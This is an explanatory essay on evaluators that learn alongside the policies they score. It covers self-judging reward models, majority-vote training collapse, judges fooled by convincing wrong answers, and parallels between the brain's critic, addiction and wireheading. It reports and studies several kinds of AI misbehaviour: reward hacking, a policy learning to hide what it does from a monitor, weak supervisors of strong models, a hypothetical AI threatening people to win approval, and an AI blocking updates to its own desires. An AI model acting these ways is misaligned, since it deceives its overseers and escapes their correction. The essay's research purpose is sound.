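A reward model can improve by learning from its own judgments, probably because its choice between the best and worst answers in a group is usually right, even if many of its closer calls are wrong. Training on these easier pairs can teach the attention module which patterns in the hidden states go with good answers, and this then helps with the harder pairs. This method works for scattered mistakes, but a consistent mistake would get into the labels. In the train example, R2M would label the answer with the invented train as better because it has the higher score, and would train the reward model to prefer it more strongly.

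R2M's reward model, like the brain's critic, shares inputs with the actor, so it can respond to features that the policy has only just learned to represent. Unlike the critic, it has no separate reward to correct it, and its updates use only information from the policy and the reward model itself. Access to the policy's representations helps an evaluator detect new behaviour, but not determine whether that behaviour is good.

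### Human comparisons for a model that judges itself

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses one model as both policy and judge. The model trains with GRPO on three kinds of task. It solves mathematics and coding problems, which a checker scores. It writes eight answers to each open-ended request and scores them itself. It also learns to judge by ranking sets of answers, mostly from public preference datasets, whose correct ranking is already known.

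For this last task, the reward is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs the model puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. With three answers there are three pairs, so getting two right gives a reward of 2/3 − 1/3, or about 0.33. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a reversed one gives −1. For the first 100 steps, the model trains only on problems with checkable answers and on these rankings, so that it learns to judge before its own scores are used as rewards.

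Lu and colleagues then varied the mixture to see which data made the model a good judge. They measured this with RewardBench, a public test of how well a model picks the better of two answers.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Reasoning problems and open-ended requests | 62.4 |
| Preference data and open-ended requests | 84.7 |
| Preference data and reasoning problems | 85.2 |
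| Separate reward model trained on preference data | 83.6 |

Without preference data, the model barely improved as a judge, even though it was scoring its own answers and getting better at solving problems. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's own scores aren't enough to make it a reliable judge, at least when it hasn't yet had any instruction training. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues cite this as evidence that this kind of training still strictly requires human preference data.

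Lu and colleagues present the score of 85.2 as a by-product of URPO and as evidence that the judge improves along with the policy. But that run included no open-ended requests, so the model never rewarded its own answers. The result shows that practice at reasoning helps a judge, which is useful even for training a separate reward model, but not that a judge improves by rewarding itself.

URPO's policy also did better than one trained against a separate reward model that gives written scores. When both started from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, URPO's policy scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval and averaged 35.7 on mathematics tests, compared with 42.2 and 32.7 for the other policy. With the newer Qwen3, their mathematics averages were almost equal.

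The preference data came from existing datasets that Lu and colleagues assembled before training, so it contained no judgments of the policy's new answers. Training on this data taught the model to judge answers in general and kept it from losing that ability. It could correct a new trick only if the trick resembled something in the old comparisons. Correcting the error in the train example would require labels on invented trains, which a fixed dataset would include only by chance.

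When one network is both the policy and the judge, updating the judge can also damage the policy. *CAFE* (2026) trains a search agent and the feedback it receives in the same network. It alternates 100 steps of reinforcement learning with one update to the feedback, and repeats this cycle five times. It uses a lower learning rate for the feedback updates so that they don't override what the agent has learned about its task.

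*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) found some evidence that feedback from a model trained alongside an agent becomes more useful as both learn. Agents that used this feedback to revise their attempts gained more reward than agents that simply tried again, and the advantage was larger late in training. This comparison with plain retries doesn't show how well feedback from a frozen model would have worked.

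### Graders that laboratories improve during training

Several companies, including DeepSeek with its V4 model, have used evaluators that learn during training. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a model that judges its own answers to open-ended tasks by comparing them using written criteria. During training, Moonshot kept updating this judge on the policy's latest answers to tasks with checkable results, using signals from checkers instead of human annotations. The labels therefore covered new behaviour, as the train example requires, but only on the checkable tasks. Moonshot expected the judge's improvement to carry over to open-ended tasks, which is plausible for judging the logic of an argument but less so for judging the tone of a condolence letter.

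DeepSeek's 2025 report on DeepSeekMath-V2 covers a harder kind of mathematics, in which the model must write full proofs and there is no final number to check. DeepSeek first trained a grader on proofs that experts had scored, then used it as the reward model for a policy that wrote proofs. As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so DeepSeek had the grader examine each new proof many times and ran further checks on whether the errors it reported were real. DeepSeek retrained the grader on the labels this process produced, which completely replaced human labels in the last two rounds.

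This can work because confirming an error that someone has pointed out is usually easier than finding it. Extra computation can then produce more accurate labels than the grader's ordinary judgments, which R2M can't do with its single set of scores. But if every attempt misses the error, the proof gets a good label, and the next grader learns that proofs like it are correct.

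## How evaluators that learn alongside the policy go wrong

When an evaluator learns from the policy it scores, the two can come to agree on wrong answers. The simplest case is majority voting, which needs no separate evaluator. The policy attempts a problem many times, the most common answer counts as correct, and every attempt that reached it earns a reward of 1. The reward depends on the policy's current most common answer, so it can change as the policy learns.

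### Training on a majority vote

Majority voting works surprisingly well at first. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). The model made 32 attempts at each problem, and the training never used the correct answers. With each of three training sets, accuracy on separate competition problems roughly doubled at its peak. With two of the sets, the peak was about as high as when training used the correct answers.

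On the third set, DAPO, which has about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the reward suddenly jumped. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by much the same final answer to every problem. Majority voting gives this behaviour the maximum reward, because a policy that always gives the same answer always matches the majority.

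In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared majority voting with four rewards based on a model's confidence in its own output. Accuracy eventually fell in nearly every setting they tried, and their most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They also tracked how often the majority-vote reward matched the reward the correct answer would have given. The match fell almost to zero by step 200 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but stayed above 80% for a related model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on reasoning.

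He and colleagues also worked out that when training uses voting and a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy for a single problem multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β).

Suppose 40% of attempts give the answer 12, 30% give the right answer, 15, and the rest give various other answers. If β is 1 and each round measures the penalty from the previous round's policy, the share of 12 rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds, while the share of 15 falls below 4%. Real updates move in the same direction but by smaller steps. If 15 had been the most common answer at the start, voting would have strengthened it instead. He and colleagues used a confidence reward to train a model on 25 problems, one at a time. Training changed whether the model's top answer was right on only 3 of them.

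### Why one answer takes over

Strengthening the most likely answer to each problem explains why a model becomes confidently wrong, but not why it gives the same answer to different problems. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which, after collapse, the model's most likely answer to all 64 multiple-choice questions was the same letter, and its accuracy was 12%. The number of training problems also affects whether training collapses. In He and colleagues' experiments, training stayed stable for 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer, but collapsed with 512 or more.

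Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on the parameters that all the problems share. In the simplest version of the model, each problem has two possible answers, A and B, and the policy makes three attempts per vote. If it answers A with probability p, training pushes it towards A with an average strength of

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is zero at 50%, strongest at about 79%, and weak again once the policy is nearly certain.

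Suppose the policy favours A on half the problems and B on the other half, with a probability of 62% in each case. The pushes cancel out in any parameter that affects all the problems alike, such as a general tendency to write A. Then chance nudges that tendency up. The A problems move to 64%, where the push towards A is 0.065, and the B problems drop to 60%, where the push towards B is only 0.048. The pushes no longer cancel, so the general tendency to write A grows further. This continues until most problems have passed 79%, above which a nudge towards the favoured answer weakens the push.

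With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of the training and takes longer to reach 79%. The shared tendency gets a contribution from every problem, so it grows just as fast as before and has more time to take over. In Ding's simulations, collapse began when

λ² × N × ln(0.096 / F)

exceeded about 2.6. Here N is the number of problems, λ is how strongly the shared tendency affects each of them, F is the push at the starting confidence, and 0.096 is the largest possible push. With λ at 0.2 and a starting confidence of 62%, the limit is about 120 problems. At 70% it is about 480, and above 79% this model never collapses.

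Ding also tested the idea in a small neural network. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. A bonus for varied answers across a batch worked less well. The instability moved to another shared direction, and accuracy still suffered. Predictions made from the network before training were no more accurate than always predicting collapse, so the theory is better at explaining the mechanism than at predicting whether a particular run will collapse.

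### Remedies for collapse

One remedy is to freeze the votes. Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model vote on every problem before training, then used the winning answers as fixed labels. Training was much more stable than with live voting and reached about the same accuracy. Some of the fixed labels were wrong, but the labels differed from problem to problem, so the policy would have earned little by repeating one answer everywhere.

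Developers can also keep a few correct answers for testing and stop training when accuracy peaks. Shafayat and colleagues found that 1% of the DAPO dataset was enough to detect the peak. *Co-rewarding* (2025) instead checks whether the policy's answers agree across rephrased versions of a question, and stayed stable in experiments where majority voting declined sharply. A policy that gave the same answer to every question would still pass that check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) argues more generally that such safeguards reduce the problem but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

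Wrong votes don't always do harm. In a study by He and colleagues, a model was trained on 32 problems for which nearly all its majority votes were wrong, and its scores on other mathematics tests still improved. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled when training without labels works.

Replacing the vote with a judge delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had a model write solutions to school mathematics problems and then used the same model, with its latest weights, to judge them. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the judge would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, closely matching a run trained on true answers. After much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising,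 and the solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

Averaging the model's judgments with those of three frozen models smoothed the reward but didn't prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the true answers to 10% of the training problems did prevent it, and 1% worked almost as well. A small outside signal was enough in this experiment, though school mathematics has unusually clear answers.

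The judge's learning may not have caused this failure. In a shorter comparison, a frozen copy of the judge worked about as well as the live one, and accuracy also declined under two other frozen judges. But sharing weights between policy and judge adds a risk that *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls "always-yes collapse". Training the shared weights can also raise the reward by making the judge more lenient, until it approves almost everything, whereas a policy with a separate judge can raise its reward only by changing its answers.

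### Shared blind spots

A judge can fail even when the policy keeps giving different answers to different problems. If the judge has no correct answer to compare against, it may rate answers mainly by how plausible they look. Training then favours the wrong answers that look most convincing.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model wrote answers, judged them, and trained with DPO to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou checked the answers against the correct ones, which the model never saw. After two rounds, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

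A more lenient judge can't fully explain this. In a smaller test, Zhou froze the original judge and showed it only wrong answers. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers the policy gave before training and 89% of those it gave after one round. The policy was making about as many mistakes as before, but they had become harder to spot.

The new mistakes also misled judges that had played no part in the training. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, and from 57% to 77% for a Qwen judge with 14 billion parameters. When a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all had to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong answers still passed. If three judges each accepted half of all wrong answers and their mistakes were independent, only one wrong answer in eight would pass all three, but adding judges helps much less when the same features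 mislead them all.

The gap between pass rate and accuracy after training depends on how often the policy is wrong. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without showing its reasoning. When models could reason step by step and started with 76% to 88% accuracy, the gap was only about 9 to 13 percentage points. The larger gap is therefore a concern mainly for problems that a model usually gets wrong.

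To fix this, Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's. When the judge was only told to recompute the answer, it accepted 72% of the wrong ones. When it had to commit first, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could still see the policy's answer. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed its own error rate on such problems, which was about 7% here. This protection is strong only for problems the judge can usually solve, and it requires answers that can match exactly, which most requests for advice don't have.

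### Co-adaptation as a cause and a remedy

Zhou's results fit a broader account of reward hacking that Wang and colleagues call the proxy compression hypothesis. Aims such as honesty and safety have many aspects, and an evaluator compresses them into a simple score. A sound proof and a plausible fake may then score the same, and strong optimization pushes the policy towards whichever is easier to produce. The third part of the account is co-adaptation, in which the policy adapts to each change in the evaluator, and the two can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

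Yet Wang and colleagues also include updating the evaluator alongside the policy among their remedies, because it can correct for distribution shift.

Both claims can be true. As in the train example, an update corrects a mistake if the new labels are right, but reinforces it if the evaluator supplies the labels itself. Cooper got outside labels from a checker during training, and URPO got them beforehand from human comparisons.

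Even when the labels are correct, the policy can move to another mistake, as the chatbot did when it stopped inventing trains and began promising refunds. Similarly, training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide what it is doing. Wang and colleagues use their hypothesis to organize findings from many studies, but it doesn't predict how often mistakes will be fixed faster than new ones appear.

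One recommendation is to either ground the evaluator in human preferences or make it compete with the policy. APO, a competitive method, alternates between training the policy to satisfy a reward model and training the reward model not to overrate the policy's latest outputs, without needing new human labels at every step. Competition can expose weaknesses that a fixed dataset would miss, but training the reward model still requires some way to identify which outputs deserve a low score.

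### When one side outpaces the other

Generative adversarial networks train two networks in competition. For example, a generator produces images while a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real photographs. The training data provides the outside signal by identifying which images are real. A discriminator that gets too far ahead rejects every generated image with near certainty, so the generator may learn little about which ones came closest to passing as real. If the generator gets too far ahead, the discriminator can only guess which images are real.

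An evaluator in reinforcement learning can stop being useful in similar ways. If it accepts or rejects all 16 of a policy's answers to a problem, GRPO gives each answer zero credit and the policy learns nothing from that problem. An evaluator that has fallen behind the policy can do more damage before its verdicts become uniform, because it may reject honest failures and accept convincing ones. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that a strong model with a weak supervisor may do well on what the supervisor can judge and sacrifice what the supervisor can't.

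In one experiment, He and colleagues trained small Qwen models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, such as using 3, 5 and 7 to make 22. The models judged their own solutions. Around step 200, the judgments became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them, but they then recovered and stayed more than 50% accurate. The true reward kept rising.

The judge probably recovered partly because checking that 3 × 5 + 7 equals 22 is much easier than finding the expression. An evaluator can therefore be less capable than the policy if its task is easier, but it still has to do that task reliably. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

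A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2*, a 2025 essay by Byrnes, noted that adversarial networks make progress mainly when the two sides are about equally capable, and asked how the brain's steering subsystem, which supplies innate reward, could guide a much larger learning subsystem. The steering subsystem takes up only about a tenth of the brain's volume and has to be simple enough for the genome to specify. The commenter suggested that the steering subsystem might use what the learning subsystem has learned, or that evolution might have had time to remove its worst flaws.

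Byrnes had already replied to an earlier version of the question. He said that neither subsystem is an agent with its own goals, so people shouldn't think of one as supervising the other. If they did, he said, they would have to say that the steering subsystem "wants" people to eat in certain conditions, and that taking Ozempic, a drug that reduces appetite, subverts this desire. The commenter agreed that the subsystems weren't separate agents but was still puzzled that such a small steering subsystem worked so well.

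The comparison with adversarial networks fits APO better than it fits the brain. A discriminator learns to tell the generator's output from real data, so each improves at the other's expense. Innate reward hardly changes within a lifetime, so it doesn't compete with the actor in this way. The brain's critic does learn, but not in opposition to the actor. The same prediction error trains both, and the critic succeeds when it predicts reward correctly, even if the innate reward it predicts is flawed. The critic and actor therefore don't have to be evenly matched, as a generator and discriminator do.

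### How supervising can change the supervisor

Byrnes sees a different danger in using a trusted, weaker AI to oversee an untrusted, stronger one. His argument concerns future AI that keeps learning as it works, as people do. The stronger system's motivations may shift as it discovers new options and new ways of understanding the world. The supervisor has to learn the same options and ideas to judge what the stronger system is doing, so its motivations may shift too. Byrnes concludes that he would gradually stop trusting the supervisor, and he calls its task "inherently corrupting".

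He also doubts that occasional checks would be enough. Suppose the stronger system has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company. Each decision depends on what the system learned during that time, so a supervisor who checked only one decision in a thousand would still have to learn much of the same material to judge it.

The most doubtful step is from learning an idea to changing one's aims. A detective can learn how a fraud works without wanting to commit one, and Byrnes argues in the same essay that knowing what other people want doesn't make an agent want it too. But a supervisor could become less trustworthy without adopting the stronger system's aims. It might have to judge new kinds of plans that its existing values don't clearly cover and that its developers never tested it on. Byrnes offers no experiment, since he is describing a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet.

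Freezing the supervisor would stop its values from shifting through further learning, but it would also prevent the supervisor from learning the ideas it needs to understand the stronger system's plans.

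## Whether a learning critic stops people from gaming their own rewards

The brain's critic learns to predict innate reward, including its flaws. If innate reward makes cake pleasant well after eating more has stopped benefiting the body, an accurate critic will predict that pleasure, and the person will want another slice. Further learning improves the prediction but does not change innate reward. A critic that keeps learning could therefore lead people to game their own rewards, much as training leads a policy to exploit a reward model.

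Addictive drugs are a good test case because some of them also interfere with how the critic learns.

### How a drug trains the critic

Cocaine raises dopamine directly, while nicotine and heroin raise it indirectly. The neuroscientist David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), worked out what this would do to a learner that uses dopamine as its temporal-difference error. With food, learning stops once the critic predicts the reward correctly, because the error is then zero. Redish assumed that a drug adds a surge of dopamine, D, that no prediction can cancel. In simplified form, the error becomes

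δ = the larger of r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D and D

Suppose a meal and a drug each give a reward of 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. The drug also causes a dopamine surge of 0.025, as in Redish's simulations. The meal's learned value rises to 1 and stays there. The drug's value also reaches 1 quickly, but its prediction error never falls below 0.025, so each further dose adds 0.0125 to its value. After another 80 doses, the critic's value for the drug is 2, although the reward is still 1.

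Normally, a prediction that is too high produces a negative error, which lowers the prediction. The drug prevents this correction by keeping the error positive. Without that lower limit on the error, the drug's value would have stopped at 1.025, so the model depends heavily on the assumption that learning can't cancel the surge. Redish thinks it highly unlikely that a real drug's value rises forever, because the body compensates for repeated doses. When he made dopamine 1% less effective after each dose, the simulated learner behaved similarly, but all the values stayed finite.

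Animals learn to seek dopamine itself. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (2013), Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues let mice press a lever to make their dopamine neurons fire, with no food or other natural reward. The mice learned readily, and unlike mice working for food, they didn't slow down as they got more stimulation. In *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques* (2016), two cues signaled the same drink for monkeys, but one also signaled a burst of dopamine stimulation. The stimulation made the monkeys value that cue more.

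Redish's model also predicts that drugs prevent blocking, in which a rat learns almost nothing about a second cue because it already expects the food. *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders as a possible factor* tested this in 134 rats. With food as the reward, rats pressed less for a blocked cue than for an unblocked one, but with nicotine there was no significant difference. This fits the prediction, although failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one.

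Another prediction is that dopamine should rise twice in an experienced user, once at the cue and again at the drug. According to *Disordered gambling*, a 2014 review, recordings from animals taking cocaine show both rises, but tests in people have given mixed results. The review also points out that, under the model, only drugs can cause addiction, which is hard to reconcile with gambling addiction. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021), Redish treats this kind of faulty learning as one of several ways decision-making can fail.

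A drug can also become more attractive without becoming more enjoyable. Redish describes experiments in which Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson changed dopamine signals in rats and watched the rats' faces for signs of pleasure or disgust. The changes affected how strongly the rats sought a reward but not how much they appeared to like it. Opioid signals did affect their apparent pleasure.

Knowing that a drug is harmful may not be enough to stop someone from taking it. *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) proposes that the brain values actions at several levels, from abstract plans down to habits. In this theory, drugs gradually inflate the value at the habit level while the value at the abstract level stays low. A person could then sincerely rate the drug as worthless and keep taking it.

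### How many users become dependent

The risk of dependence varies greatly between drugs. *How adolescent cannabis use reshapes the developing brain*, a 2026 review, cites estimates by López-Quintero and colleagues that 67.5% of nicotine users become dependent, compared with 22.7% of alcohol users and 8.9% of cannabis users. *Epidemiologic Analysis of Alcohol and Tobacco Use* describes an older US survey of people aged 15 to 54, in which the figures were about 32% for tobacco and 15% for alcohol. These figures may be lower partly because some of the younger people surveyed became dependent later.

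The 2026 review also cites a study in which people who began using cannabis as teenagers had about four to seven times the odds of developing cannabis use disorder as people who began as adults. Early users may differ from later ones in other ways, so the figure doesn't show how much of the extra risk comes from their younger brains.

By either estimate, continued learning fails to protect a large share of people who use nicotine. Yet most people who drink or use cannabis, which also affect dopamine, don't become dependent. Mice also vary. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (2026), mice poked their noses into a hole to stimulate their own dopamine neurons. The researchers then paired every third stimulation with a shock to the feet. Some mice soon cut back, while others carried on.

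Many people who become dependent on a drug later stop. *Addiction and Choice* (2013), using data from a US survey of more than 42,000 people, reports that a roughly constant share of dependent users quit each year. This fits better with the drug's value leveling off than with it growing without limit at each dose, because unlimited growth should make quitting harder the longer someone has been dependent.

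Redish's model allows for quitting, because a large enough alternative can outweigh the drug. Animals choosing between cocaine and food take less cocaine when more food is available, and people choose cocaine less often when the alternative is a larger sum of money. The model implies that such alternatives work best early, before the drug's value has grown.

### Why someone who has never taken heroin may not want it

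In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes notes that a learner of this kind can't query its reward function in advance, so it can only find out the reward for something new by trying it. The critic of someone who has never taken heroin has therefore never received heroin's reward, and can only estimate it from other experiences and from what people say.

In the comments on *Human preferences as RL critic values*, the reader who objected to Herd's theory attributed not wanting heroin to what the actor had learned from a life without it, and said that if they became addicted, the actor would also store their new liking for heroin. Herd thought both the actor and the critic would store it, and that the critic would probably change faster.

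Herd replied that people can also imagine what heroin would do to their lives, and the critic's evaluation of those consequences can lead them away from it. But on this account, if they don't think of the consequences beforehand, the critic's prediction that heroin will feel wonderful can lead them to take it.

Neither side has direct evidence about heroin, but on both accounts it matters that the critic hasn't yet learned from the drug. A person can leave a flaw in their innate reward unexplored, whereas RLHF training pushes a policy towards any flaw the policy comes across.

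### Over-sculpting and under-sculpting

Byrnes generalizes this point in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). The essay is about "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical AI with broad human-level abilities that would plan with a learned model of the world and judge its plans with a critic. Learning would update both its beliefs, as when a person hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and its desires, as when someone tries a new hobby and finds that they love it. Byrnes calls the updating of desires "sculpting".

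The longer sculpting continues, the more closely desires match the reward function, including its loopholes. Suppose the reward function rewards approval from people. An AI might at first learn to help them, but with enough learning and power it could discover that threatening their families also produces approval. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting.

Trying to fix this by freezing the AI's desires while it keeps learning facts leads to the opposite problem, under-sculpting, in which the desires extend badly to situations the AI hasn't met. Suppose developers make an AI want "human flourishing" and then freeze that desire. A new technology later makes some people happier but less independent. The AI's idea of flourishing includes both happiness and independence but doesn't settle which should count for more. A person could keep imagining the outcome and see how they feel about it, which Byrnes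 describes as repeatedly consulting innate reward, but the AI doesn't have a human's innate reward to consult.

Stopping early also preserves whatever desires developed first. Byrnes doubts that the good ones would come before the bad ones. Being caught in a lie leads directly to someone's annoyance, so he expects an AI to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before it learns "don't mislead people". If so, there would be no early period of good desires to preserve.

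The essay suggests limiting only some updates but offers no complete plan. In one version, developers would find the concept of human flourishing inside the AI, manually make it strongly desirable to the AI, and prevent later learning from weakening that desire or creating another of similar strength. Byrnes has become more pessimistic about this version since proposing it in 2023. A commenter added that the terms "over" and "under" imply a safe middle, but an AI could have both problems at once.

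Freezing an evaluator can protect or harm, depending on which evaluator developers freeze. In RLHF, they freeze the reward model, which issues reward, while the policy keeps adapting to its mistakes, so the policy can still be over-sculpted. Byrnes considers freezing the critic instead, which would stop desires from moving closer to the reward function. A person whose critic froze at age twelve could take up smoking without the critic learning to value nicotine, but their other desires would also remain those of a twelve-year-old.

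The KL penalty instead limits how much a policy's behaviour changes. Restricting behaviour is different from restricting desires, because a desire can be present for years before it affects what someone does. Byrnes gives the example of wanting to visit Paris without ever having gone. In a discussion of his essay *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he also says that he has in mind systems that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning, unlike today's language models, which he thinks get most of theirs from pretraining.

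### When correction comes too late

A critic learns from an error only after the learner has acted. This works for a bad meal, because the learner can use the improved prediction at later meals. But if a forager eats a deadly mushroom because it looks like an edible one and the critic predicts a high reward, the forager will die before it can use the improved prediction, however large the error.

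Faster learning doesn't prevent an act whose harm can't be undone, since even a learning rate of 1 changes only the next decision. The evaluator has to rate the act correctly beforehand, or something else has to prevent it. This also applies when the harm falls on others. Developers can restore an earlier copy of an AI model after a bad update, but that doesn't make a confidential file secret again if the model has already published it.

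Some actions can also prevent any later correction. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes argues that an agent that understands how its desires get updated will by default try to stop the updates, because it could achieve less of what it now wants if it stopped wanting it. Byrnes himself wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if his brain made him gradually stop loving his children. An AI with bad desires and enough control over its own training could make those desires permanent in one step, and then even a perfectly accurate error signal couldn't correct them.

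People can judge many irreversible acts by imagining the outcome first, which is how they know not to drive off a cliff without having tried it. If Herd is right that the critic responds to imagined outcomes, the critic is partly responsible for this. But it also depends on knowing what the act will lead to. Someone who mistakes a poisonous mushroom for an edible one will imagine a good outcome from eating it.

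### Rewards that fall as needs are met

One limit on gaming comes from innate reward itself, which shrinks as the body gets what it needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give this idea a precise form. They describe the body by a list of quantities, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with an ideal level called a setpoint. An animal's drive measures how far the body is from all of its setpoints:

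drive(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H is the current state of the body, hᵢ is the level of one quantity, hᵢ* is its setpoint, and n and m determine how strongly large shortfalls count. If an outcome changes the body by K, its reward is the fall in drive:

reward = drive(H) − drive(H + K)

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. With n and m both set to 2, its drive is the square root of 9 + 16, or 5. A drink that supplies 4 units of water lowers the drive to 3, so the reward is 2. A second drink of the same size leaves the animal with 4 units too many, so its drive returns to 5 and the reward is −2. A frozen reward model's scores don't fall this way, however often the policy repeats a trick.

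This kind of reward is also hard to game by repeatedly creating a need and then satisfying it. An animal that made itself thirsty in order to enjoy another drink would lose as much reward while getting thirsty as it gained by drinking. If it discounts future rewards, it loses slightly more than it gains, because the loss comes first. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps the total discounted drive lowest. Without discounting, total reward would depend only on the first and last states, so a route that nearly killed the animal could earn as much as a safe one.

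It is well established that appetite depends on need. Juechems and Summerfield note in *Where does value come from?* that an animal's speed in approaching food changes at once with how full it is, whatever its earlier training. A critic that had learned one fixed value for food would have to unlearn it after every meal. Byrnes suggests that the brain avoids this by learning to predict what a plan will lead to, such as eating a lot of food. The hypothalamus would then add value to that prediction when the person is hungry and subtract it when they are full. This explanation is a proposal, and so is Keramati and Gutkin's formula, although their model reproduces several known patterns of behaviour.

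Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also learn setpoints for things like financial stability, professional status and moral worth. If so, someone might stop chasing money once they had enough. This idea is more speculative than the evidence about food, and a learned setpoint could be very high.

Satiety can also fail to limit reward-seeking. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the brain uses food's taste and feel in the mouth to estimate what it will do for the body. Very palatable food can make this estimate wrong, which is how they explain overeating when food rich in sugar, salt or fat is freely available. Direct stimulation of dopamine neurons bypasses the body's needs, and the mice that Rossi and colleagues studied kept pressing a lever to receive it.

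A setpoint can also sustain an addiction. Redish's 2021 review describes models in which animals take cocaine to keep it at a particular level in the body, so they press the lever more often when each dose is smaller. It also describes an older theory in which the body adapts to a drug until the user needs it just to feel normal. A setpoint limits how much of something an animal seeks at any one time, but in these cases the level the animal maintains is harmful.

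### Keeping away from temptation

Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. If he smoked, his critic would learn to value cigarettes, so he doesn't try them. In the essay on sculpting, he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". People do this, though none of the studies above measures how much addiction it prevents.

Avoidance works partly because people can decide in advance. Redish describes evidence that people and other animals discount delayed rewards roughly by the formula 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay and k is a constant. Suppose k is 1 per day, a cigarette is worth 10, and not smoking it brings a benefit worth 20 three days later. With the cigarette in hand, the person values the benefit at only 20/4, or 5, and so smokes. Ten days earlier, the cigarette is worth 10/11, or about 0.9, and the benefit 20/14, or about 1.4, so the person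 would choose not to smoke and could act on that choice by not buying the packet.

People may also be able to resist a temptation they still feel. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, argue that people can't do much to change their dopamine system directly, but that this doesn't stop them from controlling how it influences their actions. They compare the dopamine system to perception, which people also can't alter at will. Their argument is philosophical, though informed by brain science, and doesn't establish how much control a particular person has.

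Deliberate avoidance preserves whatever values a learner already has. This is useful when the values are good, as with someone who wants to stay free of nicotine, but an AI with bad values could use the same strategy to avoid experiences that would correct them. Avoidance also requires knowing about the danger beforehand, and most people learn about it from others.

### Limited access to one's own brain

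People can't simply turn up their own dopamine, and Byrnes points out that brain surgery is much harder than editing an AI's code. An AI that could change its own software might alter its learning rates or give itself reward directly, which is called wireheading.

The physical barrier is well established, and some evidence suggests that it matters. Redish recounts that in the 1950s researchers found sites in the brain where electrical stimulation was so reinforcing that animals and people would trigger it themselves, even when it meant giving up many other rewards. In people, the most reinforcing stimulation wasn't always the most pleasant. Once people had an electrode in place, what they had learned over their lives about what matters didn't reliably stop them from stimulating themselves.

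Byrnes offers another reason people don't pursue reward above everything else. A child learns early on that eating sweets predicts reward. When the child grows up and learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward, the sweets already account for it. The prediction error is close to zero, so the critic attaches little value to the signals. This is the blocking effect again, applied to an idea instead of a tone. Byrnes expects most people to end up with a weak desire for reward itself, alongside their desires for other things. This is a plausible use of the theory, but he cites no experiment that tests it.

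Natural selection may also have made wireheading less common. *How Likely Is Wireheading?* observes that animals more interested in a drug than in food or sex are less likely to pass on their genes. The essay doesn't settle whether selection is the main reason wireheading is uncommon or whether newly created agents would rarely do it anyway. Selection acts over generations, so it has had little time to adapt people to cigarettes.

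### Social rewards that depend on thoughts

All of these limits concern a person's own body and pleasures. Byrnes explains why people don't exploit each other whenever they can get away with it by pointing to rewards that respond to thoughts. He imagines an all-powerful being offering him a button that would destroy a distant planet of happy aliens in return for a small bubble tea for his spouse. Nobody would ever know, but he wouldn't press it, because thinking about the aliens' suffering would immediately feel bad. An AI rewarded only for visible behaviour would be penalised only if somebody caught it.

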